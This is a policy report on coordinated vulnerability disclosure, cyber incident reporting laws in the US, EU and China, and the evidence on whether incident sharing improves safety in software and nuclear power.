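*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones. Between May and November, the share of flaws that were fixed doubled, but the number without a known fix tripled. Some of the reports without a known fix were recent, and some will turn out to be false alarms or flaws that nobody needs to fix.

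A much larger group has not reached maintainers. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of that group to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without the independent check, in some cases because they had asked for the raw findings. Anthropic therefore holds thousands of confirmed but unreported flaws, which would be very valuable to a thief. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. This lets outsiders check later what Anthropic knew and when, without revealing the details now.

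While the findings are pending, other people discover the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, identified 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Two companies independently found one of the PHP flaws. Attackers can use similar tools, although nobody knows how often they find the same flaws first.

A long disclosure deadline is harder to justify when attackers are more likely to rediscover the flaw. If an attacker has a 2% chance each month of finding a flaw that the vendor is still fixing, the chance over three months is about 6%, which may be worth risking for a well-tested fix. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over three months is about 49%, compared with 20% over one month.

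Two large finders announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026. On the 13th, Project Zero dropped its 90+30 policy and began publishing every flaw 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) set out further cuts to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. On the 16th, Anthropic announced that in January 2027 it would cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Flaws already under attack keep a seven-day deadline.

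The new policies differ on when to publish technical details once a fix is out. Google no longer delays publication to give users time to install the fix. It reasons that attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately, so further secrecy mainly gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full details. If Google is right about attackers, that wait protects hardly anyone, though it may still help against attackers who lack the best tools. The wait also makes it harder for defenders to check that a fix works, because they use the details to do so.

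They also differ on severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but a vendor with 40 reports and time to fix 10 has to choose among them, and potential damage is a sensible basis.

Vendors told Google that cutting the deadline too fast could backfire. They might fix flaws that have a deadline before more dangerous flaws that don't, or decide that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Google is lowering its deadline in stages partly for these reasons. A shorter deadline protects users only if the fix also comes sooner. If the elevator vendor needs 60 days, a 30-day deadline gives every attacker a month before the fix arrives to use a flaw that perhaps only a few would have found on their own.

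Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on, and they cannot hire more engineers when reports triple. Writing for Red Hat, a distributor of open-source software, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that even with the speed of AI, disclosure still needs a process run by people who trust one another. Finders have started to take on some of the work. Anthropic includes a proposed fix with its reports where it can and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) pays for engineers to check findings before maintainers see them.

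Anthropic's experience suggests that disclosure deadlines may be hard to keep. When it announced the shorter deadlines, it had not yet published serious flaws whose 90-day deadlines had passed, and it gave the software's maintainers 30 more days.

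## How are cyberattacks reported to governments and shared between companies?

Coordinated disclosure aims to fix a vulnerability before attackers use it. If attackers use it first, other organisations need to know how to protect themselves, and the government needs to know whether a wider attack is under way. For decades, most American companies could choose whether to tell anyone about an attack. Two attacks, one in 2020 and one in 2021, led Congress to change that.

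In December 2020, the security company FireEye announced that hackers had stolen some of its tools, and it traced the theft to a tampered update for network software made by SolarWinds. The hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had used the same update to enter nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government learned of these breaches because FireEye voluntarily disclosed the attack.

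Five months later, criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline and paid 75 bitcoins, about 64 of which the FBI later recovered. Colonial told the FBI about the attack but did not contact CISA, the federal agency whose job is to warn other companies. CISA's acting director told senators that his agency had heard about it from the FBI.

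Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act followed in 2024, but it puts the duty on a different organisation:

| | US: CIRCIA | EU: Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Waiting for a final rule | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 |
| Who reports | The victim, if it runs critical infrastructure | The maker of the hardware or software |
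| Trigger | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | A vulnerability that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security |
| First report | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | 24 hours |
| Later reports | Updates until the incident is over | A fuller notice within 72 hours, then a final report |
| Recipient | CISA | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
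| Enforcement | Subpoena and court order | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The American law

CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would cover organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, water, banking and health care. Within those sectors, the rule would apply to any organisation that is too big to count as a small business or that meets a test for its sector. A hospital with 100 beds, for example, would be covered whatever its revenue. CISA estimated that more than 300,000 organisations would qualify.

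Suppose attackers use the elevator vendor's remote login to stop every elevator in a large hospital, so that surgeons cannot move patients to the operating theatres. The hospital must report the attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying attack has happened. An unexplained stoppage is not enough to start this period. If the hospital pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to qualify.

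The hospital must then send an update whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over. These updates let it report before it understands what happened, as New York's amended reports on AI incidents also do.

CISA can request information from an organisation it suspects of failing to report an incident. If it does not get an adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce. CIRCIA has no fines for late reports. Its main incentive to report is that regulators may use information CISA obtains by subpoena, whereas the law restricts how they can use an ordinary report.

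CIRCIA also requires CISA to check whether each reported incident is part of a continuing threat, send anonymised warnings to others at risk, and publish findings every quarter. By comparison, under California's SB 53, other AI developers will see one anonymised summary a year.

CISA's reporting rule for critical infrastructure is not yet in force, so only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA for now. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, partly because of a shutdown of its parent department, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule, so the final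 version may cover fewer organisations than the proposal.

A duty to report also creates work for the agency that receives the reports. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. By September 2026, it was close to filling hundreds of vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If the new staff are not in place when the reports arrive, CISA could collect them but rarely pass on the lessons, as hospital regulators did in the 1990s.

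### The European law

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of "products with digital elements", meaning most software and connected devices sold in the EU. A maker must report a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that someone malicious has exploited it, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the elevator vendor in the earlier example sold the same product in the EU, it would not have to report the missing password when a researcher told it about the problem, but it would have to after the attack on the hospital.

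Suppose the vendor learns of the attack at 10 a.m. on Monday 5 October 2026 and releases a fix on 20 October. Its deadlines are:

- **10 a.m. on 6 October:** an early warning.
- **10 a.m. on 8 October:** a fuller notice, with a first assessment of the flaw and the attack.
- **3 November:** a final report, 14 days after the fix became available.

If the vendor is reporting a severe incident rather than an exploited flaw, the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. Such an incident could be a break-in at the vendor's offices that let someone add malicious code to an update. An incident can qualify before it does any damage, because the definition includes events that are capable of weakening a product's security.

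The vendor files once, through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. The report goes to a response team in the country where the vendor makes its main security decisions, and ENISA normally receives it at the same time. That team forwards it to the other EU countries where the product is sold. The team can hold it back in exceptional cases, such as when sharing the details would itself create a serious risk.

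Response teams also pass some of the information to the authorities that enforce the Act, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A maker that describes its mistakes candidly may therefore be giving those authorities evidence against itself. The Institute of Medicine's two separate systems were meant to avoid this problem.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) also requires the maker to tell affected users about the problem and how they can respond. The AI laws lack a clear equivalent, as the Medicare case showed. An AI version of this duty would have to protect outsiders as well as users, since an agent can break into an organisation that has never bought anything from its developer.

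In its first weeks, the platform drew administrative complaints but showed no sign of a crisis. ENISA published the portal's address only the day before the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that makers must type each notice into a web form because the platform can't yet accept reports directly from their systems, and that a notice sent to the wrong country's team may be invalid. The legal deadlines keep running if the platform breaks down. Ireland has set up an emergency email address for outages, but makers must still file through the platform once it is working again (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

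Daniel Thompson described the new duty as "not too bad" in a podcast episode recorded around the launch, *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026). This is one practitioner's first impression, and better evidence may take a while because ENISA has until September 2028 to publish its first trend report. The platform does not yet take voluntary reports of near misses. ENISA has promised to accept them in a later phase but has set no date.

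A report helps only if users install the fix. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT for other organisations took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). A 24-hour warning about the elevator software would do little for a hospital if its IT contractor did not install the fix until January.

### Sharing between companies

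Companies were warning one another years before these laws. In 1998 President Clinton asked each critical industry to set up an *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC), and banks opened one of the first the following year. Dozens now exist, in sectors including electricity, health care and aviation.

A typical exchange begins when a bank's staff receive emails with a malicious attachment. The bank's analysts record the sender's address, the website the attachment contacts, and the attachment's hash. These are *threat indicators*, data that help others recognise the same attack. The bank sends them to the centre, which can remove the bank's name, compare the indicators with other members' reports, and alert all members. Other banks then block the sender's address and search their systems for the file.

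The sender can also limit who sees the warning by giving it a colour. Red is only for the people in the conversation, amber is for the recipients' organisations and clients who need it, green is for the wider community, and clear is for anyone. The system relies on trust, but it lets a company share a sensitive detail without expecting it to become public.

The government runs a faster exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing. Congress authorised it in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also gives companies legal protection for sharing. Participants connect their computers to CISA's and send indicators of attacks, such as malicious addresses, in a standard format. CISA's computers remove unneeded personal details and send the indicators to all other participants, without identifying the source unless the source agrees. People don't have to read each message, so a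 company can block a malicious address minutes after another company sees it. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew the Act for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

Many more organisations receive these indicators than send them. In 2018 Nextgov, a news outlet covering government technology, reported that about 190 organisations and 60 federal departments and agencies were receiving data from the automated exchange. Only six organisations outside the federal government were sending any.

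Members of an information-sharing centre normally receive many more warnings than they send, even when they all report every new attack they see. If a centre has 500 members and each is the first to see two new attacks a year, each member sends 2 warnings and receives 998. The problem is members that see a new attack and don't report it.

The collective-action problem described earlier partly explains this. Sharing indicators also takes more work than receiving them. A computer can receive and block indicators automatically, but to share them, someone has to notice an attack, extract the indicators, check that they contain no customer data, and often get a lawyer's approval. Many small members have nobody to do this. By the time a cautious company has finished, the attackers may have moved to a new address, leaving the warning of little use.

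Centres could refuse to warn members that never contribute, but this would leave the weakest members exposed. It could also put other members at risk, because hackers who take over a small bank can use its email accounts to attack larger banks. Charging fees has a similar drawback. The centre for American state and local governments began charging for membership after CISA stopped funding it in September 2025, and the towns least able to pay are often the ones with no security staff.

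Indicators also contain little information about why an attack worked. Attackers can replace an address in minutes, but changing their methods is harder. The incident form that CISA introduced in November 2026 therefore includes questions about what the attackers did, based on a standard catalogue of hacking techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. According to Mascellino, CISA hopes this will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated.

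### One attack, several reports

An organisation that wants to report an attack may have to do it many times. The 45 federal requirements mentioned earlier come from the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, which also found seven more in proposed rules. The requirements differ in their deadlines and in what starts the clock. Once CIRCIA takes effect, a bank with publicly traded shares that pays a ransom could owe the following:

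| Recipient | Deadline | The clock starts when the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Its banking regulator | 36 hours | determines that a serious incident has occurred |
| CISA, about the attack | 72 hours | reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred |
| CISA, about the ransom | 24 hours | pays |
| Investors, in a public filing | 4 business days | decides that the incident is material to them |

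The last report is public, so the bank may have to announce the attack while it is still trying to remove the attackers. The inventory recommended a common definition, a common form and, for most reports, a common deadline of 72 hours. It also suggested that agencies explore a single portal.

New reporting requirements continue to arrive, including one that will soon make federal contractors that handle sensitive data report breaches within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*. CIRCIA lets an organisation skip a report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another agency within a similar timeframe and the two agencies have agreed to share it. How much this reduces duplicate reporting depends on how many agencies sign such agreements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had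 gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

The EU has the same problem, because an attack on a product can also expose personal data, which triggers a separate duty to report within 72 hours under EU privacy law. A pending EU proposal would create one entry point for reports under several laws. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, points out that the different thresholds and deadlines would remain. A shared portal would save the bank's staff some data entry, but its lawyers would still have to work out which definitions the attack meets.

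### The Cyber Safety Review Board

A report filed within 72 hours can rarely explain why an attack succeeded. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyber incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The board had members from government and industry, and it published the findings of three investigations between 2022 and 2024.

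The most important review by the US Cyber Safety Review Board concerned Chinese hackers who read the email of senior American officials in 2023. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft key that let them forge the credentials for customers' accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion, partly because it had paid for more detailed logs than Microsoft's standard service provided. Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably got the key, but later realised it had no evidence for part of it. The company corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", a conclusion Microsoft was unlikely to reach in its own reports.

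The board also had serious weaknesses. It could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Its members were part-time, and several worked for competitors of the companies under investigation, so some had to step aside from particular cases. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, but it investigated a flaw in the widely used program Log4j instead.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, and never published its findings. A board created by Congress, with its own staff and budget, would have been harder to close.

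METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach filled a similar role for AI, and it depended even more on goodwill because OpenAI could have refused to cooperate.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment in China have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule covers flaws that nobody has exploited and that have no fix. It also generally forbids researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix is available or giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

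The government has enforced this expectation. In November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw and told the program's maintainers, following the practice of coordinated disclosure. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

A state that learns of a software flaw before there is a fix can use that knowledge to protect its citizens or to attack someone else. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the Chinese ministry that receives reports of flaws shares them with other bodies. These include the country's cyber response centre, whose partners include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2022, Microsoft had noticed that Chinese state hackers were using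 more previously unknown flaws, and it thought China's new reporting rule was a likely reason.

This evidence is circumstantial. Intelligence officers apparently have access to the reports, and the number of attacks rose around when the rule took effect, but no public case shows hackers using a flaw because a company had reported it under the rule. Chinese hackers were already skilled at finding flaws on their own. Foreign companies still have good reason to worry, since nobody outside the Chinese government can check how it uses the reports.

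The EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act prompted a similar argument. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that it would give dozens of government agencies a live list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. The EU kept the 24-hour reporting deadline but added the power to delay sharing. Its rule is also much less dangerous than China's because it covers only flaws that an attacker is already using.

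The same concern applies to American plans for AI. The federal guidance invites developers to share near misses with the NSA, which both defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones. The Department of War is designing the new reporting process. A developer that reports an unfixed way to bypass its model's safeguards will want to know which part of the government can read the report.

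## Does incident sharing make an industry safer?

Incident sharing probably makes an industry safer, but few studies can separate its effect from that of other changes at the same time. Nuclear accidents became rarer after operators began sharing operating experience, and software vendors seem to fix vulnerabilities sooner once the public knows about them. But some of the worst nuclear failures followed warnings that people received but did not act on.

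### Why more reports can mean better safety

Suppose a city's elevators have 100 near misses in a year, and building managers report 10 of them. The city then promises not to fine anyone for reporting a near miss. The next year there are only 60 near misses, because managers have replaced many worn switches, but managers report half of them. Reports triple to 30 even though the elevators are safer.

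A change in the number of reports can come from a change in the number of incidents or in the share that people report. This problem affects research on US laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) studied these laws in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* and measured identity theft instead of counting breaches. They explain that many breaches entered the statistics only after a law forced companies to disclose them, so the laws appeared to cause breaches. AI incident counts will probably show the same pattern in 2027, when New York and Illinois begin to require reports.

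Some other measures depend less on people's willingness to report:

| Measure | What it shows | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Events that are hard to hide, such as deaths | Whether harm is falling | They may be too rare to show a trend |
| Repeat events, as a share of all events | Whether people learned from earlier reports | A company can describe an old cause as a new one |
| Time to fix | Whether a warning led to action | An average leaves out whatever nobody has fixed |
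| Coverage, the share of events that reach the reporting system | How much of a change in the count comes from reporting | It needs a second, independent source |

Suppose ten elevator owners receive a warning about the switch. Four replace it in ten days and six never do. Reporting that only 40% had replaced the switch after three months would be more useful than reporting an average time to fix of ten days, which sounds excellent but leaves out the six owners who never replaced it.

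Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of events. One way to estimate it is to compare two incomplete lists. Suppose a city's inspector has 40 reports of elevators that moved with their doors open, repair companies have records of 50, and 20 events are on both lists. The inspector then received reports of 20 of the repair companies' 50 events, or 40%. If the inspector's 40 reports are also 40% of all events, there were about 100. The estimate will be wrong if the lists aren't independent. For example, if building managers mainly report events that needed a repair, coverage will look better than it is. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with American commercial aircraft reach the government's reporting systems. A change in the number of reported collisions is therefore much more likely to reflect a real change than it would be in a system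 that receives reports of only a tenth of events.

Even if every accident is counted, it may take decades to tell whether sharing works. If an industry has one serious accident a year and sharing halves the rate, it should expect ten accidents in the decade before sharing begins and five in the decade after. But if sharing had no effect, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 15% of the time.

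### The nuclear record

By INPO's count, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and by 2010 most had no such shutdowns in a normal year. This trend is fairly reliable because it is hard to hide a large power plant disconnecting from the grid. The NRC's record of precursors also improved. After Davis-Besse in 2002, the agency went two decades without identifying another significant precursor, although a windstorm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa came close in 2020. The NRC put the probability of core damage from that event at about 8 in 10,000, just below its threshold of 1 in 1,000 for a significant precursor.

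Fewer shutdowns and precursors do not necessarily mean fewer expensive accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) used published sources to list 174 nuclear accidents that happened worldwide between 1946 and 2014. They included any unintended event at a nuclear facility, or elsewhere in the fuel cycle, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. To compare accidents, they converted each into a cost in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. For their main analysis, they kept only accidents that cost at least $20 million, since smaller ones are more likely to go unrecorded. They then divided the number of these accidents each year by the number of reactors in operation.

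The rate of nuclear accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s and dropped significantly after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. It then levelled off, though it may have kept falling by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the 2014 rate at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. If incident sharing reduced the rate, most of the benefit apparently came before WANO, the operators' worldwide exchange, was founded in 1989.

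Dividing incident counts by the number of reactors makes a large difference. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives raw counts from an earlier set of incidents, which averaged 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. The higher counts after operators founded INPO don't show that nuclear power became more dangerous, because there were many more reactors by then and people may also have been recording a larger share of failures.

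The change in accident costs was more worrying. The median cost of accidents above the $20 million threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest accidents became much larger relative to the rest. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better control of a complex system may suppress small accidents while leaving it vulnerable to occasional enormous ones. They also suggest that the industry began to report more of its smaller accidents, which would lower the median without making any accident cheaper.

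These findings suggest that the industry got better at preventing the kinds of accident it had seen before. They are much weaker evidence that it got better at preventing rare catastrophes, which give operators few chances to learn.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from sharing. After Three Mile Island, American plants acquired realistic control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and risk models of their own equipment, and the NRC tightened its rules and inspections. Later, companies that specialised in nuclear power bought many reactors from local utilities. Owners had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it to use as a comparison.

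Better data would not completely solve this problem, because sharing works through many of these other changes. The new simulators let operators practise the kind of accident that had confused the crew at Three Mile Island. The people who designed the training needed an account of that accident to know what to include, but the account would have been much less useful without the simulators. So it makes little sense to ask how much safer plants would have become if they had shared information and changed nothing else.

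### Do vendors fix flaws sooner when the public knows?

Researchers can study software more easily, because thousands of vulnerabilities follow different paths to publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list. It estimated that on any day when a vulnerability was still unfixed, disclosure made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day without disclosure would have a 26% chance of releasing one within 30 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, the 30-day chance would be 53%.

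*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses data from this research, shows that a simple comparison gives the opposite result, with vendors taking longer to fix publicly disclosed flaws than private ones. This is probably because researchers kept the most severe flaws private and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post estimates that secrecy lengthened the wait for a fix by about 90% for the least severe flaws but only 13% for the most severe. These figures are rough because the post treats a change in the daily chance of a fix as if it were a change in the length of the wait, and its model explains only about 15% of the variation. Still, vendors plausibly hurry to fix severe flaws anyway, so publicity would matter more for flaws they might otherwise leave for later.

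An earlier fix has less value if disclosure also brings more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to be attacked. They recorded traffic during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from a public database. Because honeypots have no legitimate users, the researchers could identify attacks without relying on victims to notice and report them.

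On average, vulnerabilities with a fix attracted more attacks than vulnerabilities that were secret or public but unfixed. This doesn't show that fixes attract attackers, since vulnerabilities with fixes also tended to be older and better known. Once Arora and colleagues accounted for timing, the results depended on what attackers already knew:

- Attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly until publication, then fell rapidly.
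- A fix for a vulnerability that was already public reduced attacks, although they crept up again later.
- A fix for a vulnerability that nobody had published caused a sudden increase in attacks, which then gradually declined.

The last result fits the concern that attackers learn about a flaw from its fix. However, the researchers had few secret vulnerabilities to study, with 38 in the first period and 5 in the last. Honeypots also attract criminals who attack computers at random, and they cannot detect a spy who targets one company.

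A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed in full with those they had disclosed in a more limited way. It found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target systems. Notes summarizing the study for *MIS 9003*, a graduate course at Temple University, add that the total volume of attacks did not change, but attackers concentrated their activity in a shorter, earlier period. A company that installs fixes quickly could benefit from that, while one that takes three months would face the attacks before it had installed them.

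These studies give some support to coordinated disclosure, but they don't show how long a vulnerability should stay secret today. The data on fixes and the honeypot data come from the early 2000s, before attackers could use an AI model to turn a fix into a working attack.

### Do breach-notification laws protect people?

Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 American states adopted laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. The states acted at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. The laws could reduce identity theft by prompting people to protect their accounts, or by giving companies a reason to improve their security.

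Romanosky and colleagues compared identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each state adopted a data breach disclosure law, using data from 2002 to 2009. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity theft whose source was known, so the fall in all identity theft would have been only about 2%.

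An effect this small is easy to miss or to find by chance. Romanosky and colleagues had found no statistically significant effect in 2008, using data that ended in 2006. Comparisons of the number of breaches before and after the laws have not found a decline either, though in those comparisons real changes are hard to separate from changes in reporting.

The details of a law may matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used complaints from 2000 onwards and a method called synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, this method builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other states whose earlier rates of identity theft were similar, then measures how far the real state departs from the mix. Kesari's estimates vary a great deal:

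| Provision | Estimated change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify affected people | Down 3–5% |
| People can sue | Down 3–5% |
| Companies must also notify a state regulator | Down about 10% |
| The law covers breaches of encrypted data | Down about 10% |
| Companies must disclose even low-risk breaches | Up about 5% |

Telling the regulator may have had a larger effect because a regulator can investigate a company and recover money for its customers, while a customer who receives a letter can do little except watch their bank account. Another possible explanation is that states with this provision were more active in fighting identity theft. The increase after low-risk notices is harder to explain. People may stop reading the letters when they get too many, but the letters may also make them more likely to report identity theft they would otherwise have overlooked.

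If companies improve security because they fear losing customers, disclosure of a huge breach should reduce sales. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this with the 2014 breach of Home Depot, an American hardware chain, in which criminals stole 56 million card numbers. Using 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 stores, it compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 stores that were farther away. Only customers of the first group could easily switch, but sales there did not fall relative to the second group.

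Hydari and colleagues conclude that notification laws may be ineffective because the presumed main incentive, fear of losing customers, is missing. Their study covers only one retailer, which is not enough to establish that. The sales estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%, although the data on store visits make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Companies have other reasons to fear a breach, including lawsuits and the cost of replacing cards. But a government that wants AI developers to improve their safeguards should not assume that customers will punish a developer that discloses an incident.

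### The shrinking federal exchange

Automated Indicator Sharing, the exchange through which CISA's computers pass on signs of attack, is a good test of whether more data means more protection. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) reviews it every two years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these totals:

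| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators almost recovered in 2024, even though the number of participants did not. A single cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 supplied 89% of the indicators available to all participants. The earlier collapse happened mainly because a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part, citing security concerns that inspectors did not specify, according to The Record. An exchange that depends so heavily on one member can lose most of its information if that member leaves.

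Inspectors blamed part of the decline on CISA's failure to recruit and keep participants. They had also complained about the content of the warnings when participation was near its peak. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information.

None of this shows whether the exchange prevented attacks. The private companies that inspectors interviewed said it was useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants asked for their views responded, and those were probably among the more satisfied. The exchange costs about $1 million a month, and as of 2025 CISA had not decided whether to keep it long term. Its legal basis is also insecure, because the law that protects companies when they share such data runs only until 11 December 2026 under a stopgap measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense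 authorization*).

### Warnings that did not prevent the next failure

The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse began with cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid. French engineers had found such a crack at the Bugey plant in 1991. The NRC had warned American plants about acid corrosion in 1988 and about cracked tubes in 1997. In 2001, after the Oconee plant in South Carolina found more dangerous cracks, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

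Workers at Davis-Besse found the hole in the reactor's lid in March. There had been signs of it inside the plant for years, including rust that repeatedly clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. The NRC's own review concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant operating experience. More sharing would have done little to help, because the plant already had the warnings and needed someone to look under the acid deposits on the lid.

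The lesson from a flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France also spread poorly. In December 1999, a storm pushed water over the plant's dykes. The water entered two reactor units and disabled some of their safety pumps, showing how one event could knock out several backups at once. The operator, Électricité de France, raised the dykes, and French authorities re-examined flood protection at other plants.

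Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) made no comparable improvements at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008, its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ground under the reactors. Managers asked for further study instead of building new defences. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant's emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. TEPCO's own calculation was clearly relevant to the plant, even if the company could have argued that a storm flood at Blayais, on a French estuary, was not. TEPCO could still have learned from Blayais about protections that did not depend on predicting the height of a wave, such as watertight doors and a generator on higher ground.

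In other cases, TEPCO hid the information, so no one could learn from it. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected its reactors for General Electric told the Japanese government that the company had falsified inspection records. The regulator took two years to make the matter public, and revealed the engineer's identity to TEPCO in the meantime. TEPCO's clean records had looked like evidence of safety until 2002, when the company admitted to 29 suspected cases of falsification from the late 1980s and 1990s, some of which concerned cracks inside reactors. It had to shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

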